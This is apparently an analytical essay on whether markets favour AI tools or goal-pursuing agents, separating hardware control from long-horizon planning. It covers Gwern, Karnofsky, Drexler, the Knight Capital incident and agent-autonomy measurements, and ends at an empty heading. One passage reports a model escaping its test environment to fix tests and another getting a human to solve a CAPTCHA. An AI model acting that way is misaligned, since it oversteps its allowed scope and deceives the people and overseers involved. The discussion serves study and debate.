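# Physical Embodiment and Goal-Directed Agency in Arguments about Which AI Systems Markets Favour

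## Two properties: controlling hardware and pursuing long-term goals

Researchers and forecasters have long disagreed about which kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) will become common under competition. Some expect "tools", which in this debate usually means systems that inform people who then act. Others expect "agents", a looser term for anything from a system that acts at all to one that pursues goals over months. Both camps point to products that companies already buy, such as industrial robots, driverless cars and programs that write software. Some of these products both control hardware and independently pursue a goal through a long series of steps, so it is easy to mistake demand for one property for demand for the other.

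A household thermostat controls hardware, turning a heater on and off for years without anyone confirming its decisions, but it does not plan. A software agent that spends hours looking for a fault in a large program pursues a goal without controlling any hardware. It reads files, guesses at the cause, edits the code, runs a test and revises its guess. By February 2026, some systems built from several such agents were operating for hours on their own, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models.

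Direct actuation means that a system's commands move hardware without a person carrying them out. A system can have this without embodiment, which means having a physical body with sensors and moving parts, as a robot or a driverless car does. For example, a program that opens valves in a refinery has direct actuation but no robot body. An embodied machine does not necessarily make its own decisions, since a person can steer a robot from a distance, which is called teleoperation. Long-horizon goal pursuit means choosing and revising a long chain of dependent steps towards a goal when the person who set the goal has left the method to the system. The horizon is how far ahead the system's decisions depend on one another.

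An approval step requires a person to accept an output before it takes effect. A designer can add one before a motor moves or before a software agent makes its next edit, and can remove it later without changing anything else. Market selection is the process by which buying, investment and competition make some kinds of system more common than others. Any claim about it depends on what buyers were paying for. For example, thermostat sales are good evidence that households will pay for automatic switching, but no evidence that they want a heating system that plans.

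### Running time and horizon

The thermostat also shows why a long running time is different from a long horizon. In *Agent Design Space*, a section of their 2023 textbook on AI, David Poole and Alan Mackworth list everything a simple thermostat needs to represent. The device is either off or heating, and the room is cold, comfortable or hot, which makes six combinations. The thermostat heats if the room is cold, switches off if it is hot, and carries on with what it was doing if it is comfortable. This rule never refers to a later moment, so even over ten winters the thermostat doesn't plan any decision as a step towards another.

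Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make a similar point with an imaginary vacuum cleaner in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The cleaner perceives which of two squares it occupies and whether that square is dirty, so it can receive four different inputs. There are 4^T possible sequences of inputs over T time steps, a number with more than 600 digits when T = 1,000. Yet one short rule covers them all: suck if the square is dirty, otherwise move to the other square. If clean squares stay clean and each earns a point per step, no other program can expect a higher score over the thousand steps, so the length of the run adds nothing to what the program must work out.

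As a general test, the same chapter distinguishes "episodic" tasks, in which each decision stands alone, from "sequential" tasks, in which the current decision can affect all later ones. Russell and Norvig class picking parts off a conveyor belt as episodic, because the robot normally considers each part in isolation, and chess and taxi driving as sequential. They add that the robot should adjust if a large batch of defective parts came through, so the label depends partly on how one defines the task.

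METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, applies a similar test to long tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

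METR's "time horizon" measures the length of such tasks by how long they take a human expert. Its researchers time skilled people on each task and fit a curve relating a model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. It measures difficulty, and the model usually finishes much faster than the person. So the mismatch can run the other way, with a short running time and a long horizon. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Around the same time, Anthropic found that the median uninterrupted turn in Claude Code, its programming agent, lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly, since one is task difficulty in a test and the other is elapsed time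 with real users who interrupt. By May 2026 METR's newest measurements exceeded the range its tasks could support, and it was marking anything above 16 hours as unreliable.

These horizons vary by kind of work. Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The January 2026 note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, and a horizon of roughly two minutes for Claude 4.5 Sonnet when making coffee in the real world. A model that can complete a long chain of dependent steps in a code base may fail almost at once in a kitchen, which is one more reason to judge physical and digital work separately.

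The textbook term "infinite horizon" can mislead here. Poole and Mackworth sort planners by how many stages ahead they look, and they call a planner "infinite horizon" if it plans on going on forever. Their example is the module that keeps a legged robot upright, which can never stop because the robot could always fall. The term means that the process has no natural end, so a balance controller might fit it while weighing only the next moment or two of movement. Its horizon would then be short in the sense used here. Poole and Mackworth also note that modules in the same robot can have different horizons, with one balancing without end while another plans a coffee delivery.

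### What the textbook definition covers

Much of the confusion between the two properties starts with the word "agent". In the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, Russell and Norvig defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as "perceiving its environment through sensors and ..." ("actuators" in later editions). Although the wording suggests robotics, the definition also covers software. Their software agent senses keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and it acts by displaying text, writing files and sending packets. The thermostat and the debugging program both qualify, and the definition doesn't specify how far ahead an agent must plan.

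The term "actuator" is just as broad. In the chapter's table of example systems, the actuators of a refinery controller are valves, pumps and heaters, while the actuator of a medical diagnosis system is a screen that displays questions, tests and referrals. Only the refinery controller has "direct actuation" as defined above, because it moves hardware, while the diagnosis system gives advice that people may or may not follow.

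Franklin and Graesser (1996) noticed this breadth early. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, they pointed out that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. They proposed a narrower definition, under which an agent must act over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and in a way that affects what it later senses. This excludes a payroll program, which runs once and then waits to be called again, but still includes a thermostat, as they acknowledge. Their "over time" condition requires a process that runs continuously, but doesn't require long-term goals. They also quote a 1991 definition by José Brustoloni that requires purposeful action "in the real world", which excludes all software, including the debugging agent.

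Later usage is also inconsistent. *Agents*, a set of university course slides, lists both thermostats and Google Maps as agents, although a map service that suggests a route is a standard example of a tool in the debate about markets. A commenter in the forum thread *Do we have a clear idea what we mean* denied that either a Roomba or an air conditioner with a thermostat is an agent. OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes "AI agents", which perceive and act with some autonomy in physical or virtual environments, from "agentic AI", which generally refers to several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over extended periods.

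Russell and Norvig present their definition as a way of analysing systems and warn against using it to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They write that one could call a pocket calculator an agent and learn very little about calculators. The same chapter separates reflex agents, which respond to the current input by rule, from goal-based agents, which consider what their actions will bring about. An argument about markets becomes misleading when it uses "agent" in the broad sense without those distinctions. A premise such as "firms prefer machines that act without waiting for a person" may be true of thermostats but then seem to support a conclusion about machines that pursue goals for months.

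### Three frameworks that separate the properties

More recent work on AI governance breaks agency into parts. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to give a yes-or-no definition and list four characteristics that increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so;
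- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person in between;
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it behaves as if its designers had built it to achieve a quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or makes predictions over a long period.

Their illustration compares two systems that don't control hardware. A search engine leaves its user to choose queries, read papers and compile a literature review. A more agentic system would need only the topic, and would search for papers and compile the review itself.

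Their paper uses physical machinery chiefly as a contrast. They say many factory robots are highly autonomous "but do not have agency", because such robots stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making. But a system confined to one building could still plan a great deal, and the four characteristics give a better reason. A robot that repeats a programmed weld has a very direct impact, but its engineers have specified the method and its decisions form no long chain. The fourth characteristic needs care, since a program that only forecasts the weather decades ahead would score on it without choosing any action. Long-horizon goal pursuit, as defined above, covers dependent decisions, not mere prediction.

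Chan and colleagues also report significant economic and military incentives to build increasingly agentic systems. They may well be right, but their claim covers all four characteristics together. An employer who wants fewer people in the loop is paying for directness, while one who wants to hand over a whole project is also paying for underspecification and planning. Evidence about the first employer therefore does not settle what the second will do.

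In the same year, OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. They define "agenticness" as the degree to which a system can achieve difficult goals in complex environments, adapting as needed and with little human supervision. They break it into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution, and include long time horizons in environmental complexity. They state that agenticness is "not tied to physicality", and that many digital systems have more of it than most robots. Physical consequences still matter, because independent execution in, say, a driverless car raises both the risks and the opportunities, but those consequences depend on where the system is used.

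*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) has the most detailed scheme, which scores systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction, on a scale adapted from the one for driverless cars. Goal complexity ranges from a single aim that the system pursues directly, through many subgoals that it must balance and order, to goals that it generates itself. Generality is the range of tasks a system can perform. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with the kind of surroundings it operates in.

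| Causal impact | Simulated environment | Mediated environment | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A simulated environment has controlled boundaries and often allows a reset. In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output, decide or act. In a physical environment, it affects physical objects without a person acting as intermediary.

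Goal complexity has its own scale, so a system can score high on it without controlling any hardware. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude 3.5 Sonnet with software tools a 4 for goal complexity, the same as a Waymo driverless car, though the car scores higher on efficacy. The efficacy score is less helpful for separating the two properties. Below the top row of the efficacy matrix, each move right or down adds one point, so a 3 can mean complete control of a simulation, moderate influence through people, or slight control of real objects. To tell whether a system controls hardware, readers have to look at its column rather than its total score. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the matrix as a first heuristic and say that its weights may need adjusting.

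The columns also do not cover every kind of action. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel introduce efficacy by contrasting an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes market transactions worth millions of dollars. The recommendation fits the mediated column, but the executed trade does not fit comfortably in any column. It is not a simulation, no person stands between the program and the market, and no tangible object is handled. Yet it has the persistent and possibly irreversible effects that they associate with physical environments. The same difficulty arises in their profile of Claude. They describe the model as acting mainly through a mediated environment, but with some capacity to shape the world more directly through API calls, which are requests that one program sends to another.

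The gap is large for any argument about markets, because much of the recent demand has been for direct digital action. Software engineering alone accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its public API in early 2026. The same sample suggests that actions with physical effects can be much less autonomous than purely digital ones. Anthropic had Claude rate almost a million tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy, meaning how far the system operated independently of instructions. Calls related to moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 2.9, while calls that executed cryptocurrency trades for profit averaged 7.7. The ratings are rough, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades went through or whether some of the activity was simulated, so the contrast is only suggestive.

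### Three questions for any deployed system

Taken together, the frameworks point to three questions that one can ask of a product before treating its sales as evidence about market selection.

Whether a person must approve each action often depends on a setting. Shavit and colleagues imagine an assistant that is supposed to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake but instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. They note that the company that deployed it could have prevented it from acting without explicit approval. Claude Code asks for manual approval of each action by default, but users can switch this off. According to Anthropic, users with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, so people may still be watching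 even when they don't approve each action.

An AI system's output can reach the world as advice, digital action, instructions to people or commands to machinery. A warehouse program could report that a shelf is nearly empty, place an order with the supplier, send a worker to fetch more stock, or start a conveyor. The same calculation might lead to any of the four. Advice and instructions both rely on people to act, but advice leaves them more choice. A driver can ignore a suggested route more easily than a courier can ignore an assigned delivery. The broad sense of "agent" does not distinguish between these kinds of output. In *Agents Situated in Environments*, Poole and Mackworth apply the word to a thermostat, a team of mobile robots and a diagnostic adviser that perceives and acts only through people.

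**How long and how open is the goal?** A goal's length is the number of steps that depend on earlier ones, which can be approximated by the time a skilled person would need. Its openness is how much of the method the system must find for itself. Following a fixed recipe of five hundred operations is a long task with no openness, while improving one photograph is open but short. Long-horizon goal pursuit requires both length and openness, and it can be hard to separate from the question of approval. METR asks whether a three-year time horizon would mean replacing a person who still gets a manager's feedback throughout the project, or doing the whole job independently. It says its tests can't settle this because none of them involves going back and forth with a human.

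## Gwern's argument that markets favour agents

Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and the post explained why GiveWell was not recommending the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He objected, among other things, that the institute assumed a future general AI would be an agent, even though practically all existing software could run as a tool.

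Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as short programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely effects of A and some good alternatives. The agent executes A. Google Maps was his main example of a tool, since it scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also have worked as a tool by displaying its top candidate answers with a score for each.

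The programs differ only after the calculation, in whether a person must approve A before it is executed. Executing A might mean turning a steering wheel or sending an email. P might be the minutes saved on one drive or a company's profit over ten years, and a tool could work out a ten-year plan and print it. Karnofsky also describes an agent as acting to maximise a "utility", which suggests something more driven than a program that executes the action it has calculated, but the two-step version doesn't require that extra drive.

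Karnofsky's tool treats its data as fixed, and when more data would help, it explains what it would collect and why. He expected people to loosen control gradually. Once it was clear that a step of human review worked as intended, the operators could let the program skip it. He also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did, and replied that this called for security measures against people who launch unsafe agents. His reply concerned reckless programmers more than ordinary businesses, which might remove the human reviewer because the reviewer is slow or expensive.

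### The cost of waiting for a person

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern answers Karnofsky by arguing that agents will earn more than tools because they act. Gwern also argues that agents will become more intelligent, because the methods that let a program choose actions also let it choose what to learn and how to compute. If both claims are right, companies that stick with tools will fall behind in both earnings and the intelligence of their systems.

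Gwern begins the commercial argument with the delay that human approval adds, using Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when one part of it speeds up. If each cycle takes h minutes of human approval and w minutes of everything else, making everything else s times faster cuts the cycle from h + w to h + w/s. The cycle still takes at least h minutes however large s becomes, so the speed-up can't exceed (h + w)/h. When approval takes half the cycle, this limit is 2, the figure Gwern gives for a trading system in which a person accounts for 50% of the delay.

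The pressure to drop approval grows as the machine improves. Take a job that a person needs 30 minutes to review, whoever or whatever did it:

| Time to do the job | Cycle with review | Review's share of the cycle | Speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 minutes | 270 minutes | 11% | 1.1 times |
| 60 minutes | 90 minutes | 33% | 1.5 times |
| 12 minutes | 42 minutes | 71% | 3.5 times |
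| 1 minute | 31 minutes | 97% | 31 times |

If an agent does a job in 12 minutes and the review takes another 30, making the agent infinitely fast would shorten the cycle from 42 minutes to 30, while dropping the review would shorten it to 12. The job could be drafting a contract or fixing a block of code, so no hardware is involved.

The table is calculated as if the agent sits idle during the review. If the jobs are independent, the agent can start the next one, and the company can hire more reviewers to keep up. Reviewing five jobs an hour would occupy two and a half people, so the cost of approval would be mostly wages. Delay is harder to avoid when each step can't start until the last is approved. Ten dependent 12-minute steps take seven hours if each has its own half-hour review, but two and a half hours with a single review at the end. A company can therefore save most of the time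 and still have a person approve the result, provided the system can complete all ten steps without going wrong. Delay can thus be a reason to favour longer horizons, but only for work that already consists of long chains of steps.

Reviews also catch mistakes. If one job in a hundred contains an error that the reviewer would find, a 30-minute review saves time on average whenever such an error would waste more than 50 hours of work. Gwern expects this benefit to shrink, because people lose the ability to check a system that is better than they are, and eventually spoil more than they correct.

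Part of Gwern's evidence comes from "advanced chess", in which people play with computer assistance. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players below grandmaster level left most of the play to the program and chose among its suggestions. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people largely limited themselves to preparing openings. This bears directly on approval, because the game and its goal stayed the same while the person's role shrank. But a chess game has a clear result, so players could find out fairly soon that they were making the play worse. A bank that stopped checking its loan decisions might not find out for years whether stopping had done harm.

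Gwern also notes that human error now causes most airline accidents, and doubts whether pilots who oversee autopilots make flying safer. That statistic leaves out the accidents pilots prevented, so it can't show whether they do. Military drones are a better example. Gwern reports that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that operational pressure seemed to be making those pilots approve actions without scrutiny. A drone has a body whether or not someone on the ground authorises its actions, so here too the pressure is on the approval step.

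### Knight Capital's order router

In high-frequency trading, programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, far too fast for a person to approve each order. The programs have no bodies, and many do little planning. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* argues separately that a planning tool would often recommend being turned into an agent. A commenter on the post wrote that high-frequency trading programs repeat fairly simple instructions and "are mostly just fast", and compared such a system to a shotgun rigged to fire when someone opens a door.

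Gwern finds it unsurprising that the American broker Knight Capital suffered a huge trading loss in 2012. He reasons that a high-frequency firm can't keep many people in the loop and stay profitable, so people struggle to diagnose a failure and stop it before the losses mount. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

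The system at fault was SMARS, a high-speed router that handled about 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares. It received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's platform and sent each one to exchanges as one or more "child" orders. It didn't decide which shares were worth owning, so it was simpler than the strategies usually called "high-frequency trading". Its servers still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg.

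In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. When customers' orders arrived with that flag on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. It processed 212 parent orders and kept sending child orders for about 45 minutes. These led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second, and Knight lost over $460 million.

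SMARS acted without approval and needed neither a body nor a long horizon. The main link between its successive decisions was a running count of shares, and the runaway trading happened because Power Peg no longer had that count. The SEC lists faster execution and some lower costs as the benefits of automated trading to investors. The router's share of the market is good evidence that buyers will pay for digital action without approval where speed matters, but not that they want software to choose its own strategy for the coming year.

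The SEC's findings also complicate Gwern's explanation, because several of the missing safeguards did not require anyone to approve trades. A second technician could have checked the installation, and the SEC found that a written procedure requiring this could have prevented the incident. An automatic control could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, or halted trading when the firm exceeded a financial limit. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that identified an error as "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The delay argument applies only to checks that slow the trading cycle, so a firm can take people out of individual trades and still have them inspect new software and set limits.

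Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool didn't display the relevant limits and fell behind during heavy trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. This supports Gwern's point about how hard it is for people to intervene in a fast system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The rule requires brokers to control the risks of their access to exchanges, including those from automated trading, but it doesn't require a person to approve each order.

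### Results instead of advice

Delay aside, Gwern argues that people want results and regard advice as a poor substitute. An investor wants money, not a stock tip that is good for a few microseconds. A military force hunting someone has little use for a drone that reports where the target was an hour ago. Someone using Google Maps would rather have a driverless car take them to their destination.

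Some results, such as transport, require hardware, while others, such as trading profits, don't. The horizon depends on how many dependent steps lie between the request and the result. Another of Gwern's examples, finding a particular personal photo, requires neither hardware nor a long horizon, and a program that displayed the photo would count as a tool by Karnofsky's definition. In each example, a person would rather not do the work between the request and the result. This is a reason to hand over work of any length, physical or digital, but the examples don't show which kind of work buyers most want to hand over.

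Gwern allows that legal regulation, fear of very bad outcomes and the risk that one hack could affect a whole fleet might slow or stop adoption. Gwern still concludes that buyers will systematically prefer agents unless agents are considerably worse, and that the pressure "will always be there". This claim is about the direction of pressure, so it is compatible with a market in which many tools survive. That makes it hard to test against sales figures without specifying how much worse an agent must be for buyers to reject it and how long the change should take.

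The essay's best evidence that a company gained from a longer horizon comes from YouTube. The site had chosen recommendations by predicting which video a viewer would watch next. It then adopted REINFORCE, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards that follow its actions. Unlike the old method, the new one took account of each recommendation's later effects. In a 2019 talk that Gwern quotes, the work's lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. Neither version controlled hardware or waited for an employee to approve each suggestion, so the comparison isolates the effect of the horizon better than Gwern's other commercial examples do. But the system still had a narrow task, and engineers had specified most of the method, so the result supports looking further ahead much more strongly than it supports giving a system an open-ended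 goal.

### The claim that agents include tools

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a "trivial proof" that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can behave as a tool by choosing only to communicate. It will therefore perform as well as the tool where acting is useless, and can perform better where acting helps.

Gwern states two conditions for the proof. The agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a horizon distant enough "to pay for the exploration". Suppose that trying an unfamiliar method loses 10 units but might reveal an improvement that gains 1 unit per use. A system that considers only its next five uses should never try the method, but one that considers the next hundred should try it if the chance of success is better than one in ten. An agent may therefore need a longer horizon to beat a tool in unfamiliar surroundings. The proof doesn't show that buyers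 will want to provide one, and a short horizon may be enough where little remains to explore.

The proof covers only performance, but buyers also care about risk and price. An agent may be able to do things that a buyer cannot rely on it to do properly. A bank, for example, might prefer software that cannot send money over software that can but has learned when not to. The ability to send money is an extra option, but the bank may see it as a liability.

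### Actions inside a computation

Gwern's claim that agency makes a system more intelligent relies on a much wider meaning of "action". Early in the essay, tools are AIs without the means to affect the outside world directly, "such as robotic arms". Later, an action can be any choice that an algorithm makes about its own inputs, computation or training. Gwern sorts these choices by where they occur:

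| Where the choice occurs | What the system chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| During a computation | Which parts of the input to concentrate on, and how long to keep computing | Attention mechanisms in translation programs |
| During training | Which examples to learn from next, and how much to adjust the network | Learned schedules for the size of each adjustment |
| In the data set | Which new examples to request | An image classifier that asks for more photographs of cats |
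| In the network's design | The number and type of layers | Automated searches for better designs |
| In an environment | Which move or experiment to try | AlphaGo's games against itself |

The gains from such choices can be large. Gwern cites a result about active learning, in which a program chooses which examples to have labelled. Suppose a program has to find the point on a line where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". It has no body and no goal beyond a good estimate. With randomly chosen examples, the number of labels it needs for an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε, so an error of 0.1% takes on the order of a thousand labels. If it always requests the label at the middle of the remaining range, each label halves that range, so the number grows with log(1/ε) and about ten labels are enough.

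Gwern says the final category concerns environments that "aren't purely virtual", but the examples are AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and a program that plays Atari video games. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. This training took place entirely in software, and it taught AlphaGo to win through long sequences of dependent moves.

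Gwern returns to the robot arm later in the essay, imagining a system trained to grip an object from a data set of random arm movements. A successful grip takes a long sequence of precise movements, so the data would probably contain no successes to learn from. A system that tries its best guess, learns from the result and tries again can make progress. Gwern applies the same reasoning to Go, where random play almost never reaches the positions worth studying. The advantage in both cases comes from trial and error, which doesn't require a robot arm.

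A system that makes such choices while it learns need not act without approval once a company sells it. Attention mechanisms are standard in language models, including those that only answer questions. A Go program that trained against itself can display the move it rates highest and let a person play it. Karnofsky lists the chess program Rybka among his examples of software that can easily run as a tool. So if Gwern is right that these choices improve intelligence, developers of tools have the same reason to use them, and the result may be a more intelligent tool rather than an agent.

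Gwern would resist drawing the line there, seeing no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only a series of layers. The more layers a system can control, the more it can do. Gwern again uses the example of Google Maps, which changes the traffic it has to predict because countless drivers follow its directions. In a footnote, Gwern adds that Google is doubtless running constant tests on users to increase their use of the service, and suggests that it has become a "secret agent" despite its design. That may be a fair description of the company and its software taken together. But if Google Maps is an agent, very little commercial software is a tool, so there is almost nothing to compare agents with when claiming that markets prefer them to tools.

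### Several senses of "agent"

Gwern appears to mean action in general and to make no claim about bodies. Robotic arms are one example of a way to affect the world, and Gwern moves between trading programs, drones and neural networks because the argument is meant to cover all of them. More recent definitions of agents don't specify hardware either. In October 2025 the programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI was defining an agent as a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user. Willison found this vague and prefers to define agents as language models that call tools, meaning other programs, in a loop to achieve a goal.

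This breadth is a bigger problem when the conclusion is about long-term goals. The forum post *AGI isn't just a technology* says that only humans make long-range plans with subgoals, and calls it implausible that developers will stop short of "fully agentic" AI. It relies on Gwern's essay for this, saying that agents are desirable because they "can actually do things". A thermostat can also do things without making long plans, so the argument needs evidence of demand for long plans as well, such as the YouTube result or sales of software that completes long projects.

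*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, takes a similar step. It says that AI companies are making their systems agentic because this makes business sense and users want it. Its examples include a model that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another that thought of a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. These models had no bodies, yet they found their own way to a goal in several steps. The examples are evidence of what the models could do, but much weaker evidence of what customers were paying for.

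A reply in the forum thread *Why does AGI need a utility function* separates four senses of "agent": something that acts unprompted, something that acts on another's behalf, something with goals of its own, and something with free will or consciousness. The commenter argues that Gwern's claim is clearly false in the first sense, because most software is passive. Spreadsheets and word processors do nothing until someone uses them, and versions that act unprompted have not displaced them. Trading software does act unprompted and on its owners' behalf, but its owners don't want it to have a will of its own, since it might lose their money or break the law.

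Gwern does not respond to this list in the thread, but the essay suggests an answer to the point about spreadsheets. Gwern's agents differ from tools because they act without a person carrying out each output, and a program can do that even if a user has to start it. Some coding agents do nothing until a programmer gives them a task and then work on it for hours. Software that waits for a prompt can therefore still pursue a goal over a long time, so its popularity is weak evidence against Gwern's argument.

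The objection about goals is stronger. A firm that stops approving individual orders wants its software to pursue the firm's goal within limits, and Knight's loss is a reason to tighten those limits. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists economic value among the reasons people give for expecting superhuman AI to be goal-directed. In the forum version, *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, Grace objects that the goal-directedness favoured by economic pressure may not be the kind that implies "a zealous drive to control the universe". A client might pay for a system that pursues a project for months and still reject one that pursues its own aims. Gwern's reading list also includes Eric Drexler's opposing view that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

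## Drexler's argument that markets favour task-limited services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argues that buyers want tasks done, and that a growing collection of AI services could do any task they would pay for. A single agent with broad goals would therefore offer "no compelling value". This conflicts with Gwern's claim that buyers will prefer agents. Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, was responding to a common picture of advanced AI as one machine that keeps improving itself until it can do everything.

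Gwern and Drexler disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they use "agent" differently. Gwern counts any program that acts without approval as an agent. Drexler rejects a much narrower category, the "AGI agent" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), which is a single system that has every ability, modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals in the world. He expects companies to build many simpler agents, which he counts as services. A program that trades shares within fixed limits would fit both predictions.

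### Buying one task at a time

For Drexler, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Customers value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and they care about its quality, reliability and cost. No service needs every ability; a translator, for example, doesn't have to plan routes. Customers will keep wanting new services, but AI services can increasingly do the tasks involved in building them, from working out what the client wants to testing and upgrading the product. A full set of services, including ones that develop new services, could then do whatever a general agent could.

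That last step is true almost by definition, since Drexler writes that the C in "comprehensive AI services" is effectively equivalent to the G in AGI. So the argument so far shows only that buyers would have an alternative to the general agent. Whether they would choose that alternative depends largely on cost.

Drexler gives several reasons to expect task-limited services to be cheaper or better. Developers pay for abilities that a task doesn't need, so competition should remove them, just as racing cars aren't built to carry a busload of passengers. Developers can test a fixed product thoroughly before releasing it, whereas a system that modifies itself may soon differ from the one that passed the tests. Clients can also compare proposals from rival services, or have one service look for faults in another's work.

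He also argues that machines learn more cheaply when they pool their experience. If N driverless cars send their data to one developer, gathering a given amount of experience takes 1/N as long, and each car's share of the training cost also falls to 1/N. One car would need more than eleven years of nonstop driving to collect 100,000 hours of experience, which a fleet of 100,000 cars collects in an hour. If the developer promptly corrects each new kind of error, a particular car has at most a 1/N chance of being the one to encounter it.

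These reasons count against different features of the AGI agent. Pooling experience counts against a machine that learns only from its own, but a company could also pool the experience of thousands of agents with broad goals. Testing counts against self-modification, and the cost of unneeded abilities counts against generality. None of these reasons shows that a customer would rather set many small goals than one large one.

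Drexler's argument relies on the claim that practical tasks are naturally limited in scope and duration. His hardest case is curing cancer, which other writers had used to show how a single agent with a broad goal might go wrong, for example by kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replies that biomedical research consists of many jobs, including developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems, allocating money and treating patients. Different AI systems could do these jobs and coordinate them, and laws and institutional rules already require people to oversee much of the work. He finds it hard to imagine a developer treating all of it as one task for a generic system to learn.

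### Robots as services

A service in Drexler's sense can involve physical action. He lists steering cars alongside translating languages and recognising faces, and his other examples include caring for a patient and disarming an opponent. He calls driverless cars agents and uses them as his main example of pooled learning. He also expects future systems for studying cancer to perform experiments in particular laboratories.

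An AI system provides a service, in this sense, if its task has limits. Drexler describes conventional objectives as bounded in purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. Software for a driverless car drives particular cars, usually on particular streets, to destinations the passenger chooses. By the same standard, a robot that moves shelves around a warehouse provides a service. So does a humanoid robot that folds laundry or empties a dishwasher on request, even though its body could do many other jobs.

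Growth in robotics is therefore no evidence against Drexler. It isn't strong evidence for him either, because the robot market could grow while companies also gave software open-ended goals. A robot would be a difficult case for him if its owner told it to look after a farm for ten years and let it decide what to grow, which machinery to buy and when to sell. The difficulty would come from the open-ended goal, so a program that managed the same farm by instructing hired workers would raise it too.

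Drexler also accepts much of the case for removing approval steps. In missile defence and high-frequency trading, he says, the advantages of speed will tend to favour direct AI control. But he expects people to keep control of strategy, where quality matters more than speed. A system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can choose one by instinct. A plan made slowly can still provide for a fast response, as American nuclear strategy does. He adds that senior decision-makers will probably want to keep their authority.

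This division between tactics and strategy leaves out most of the decisions in an ordinary company, such as which supplier to try next or which fault to fix first. These decisions don't have to be made as quickly as those in missile defence, but there are too many for senior staff to make. A company that delegates them one at a time is buying services, but if it delegates a year's worth at once, it is buying something with a long horizon.

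### Barak on where the intelligence comes from

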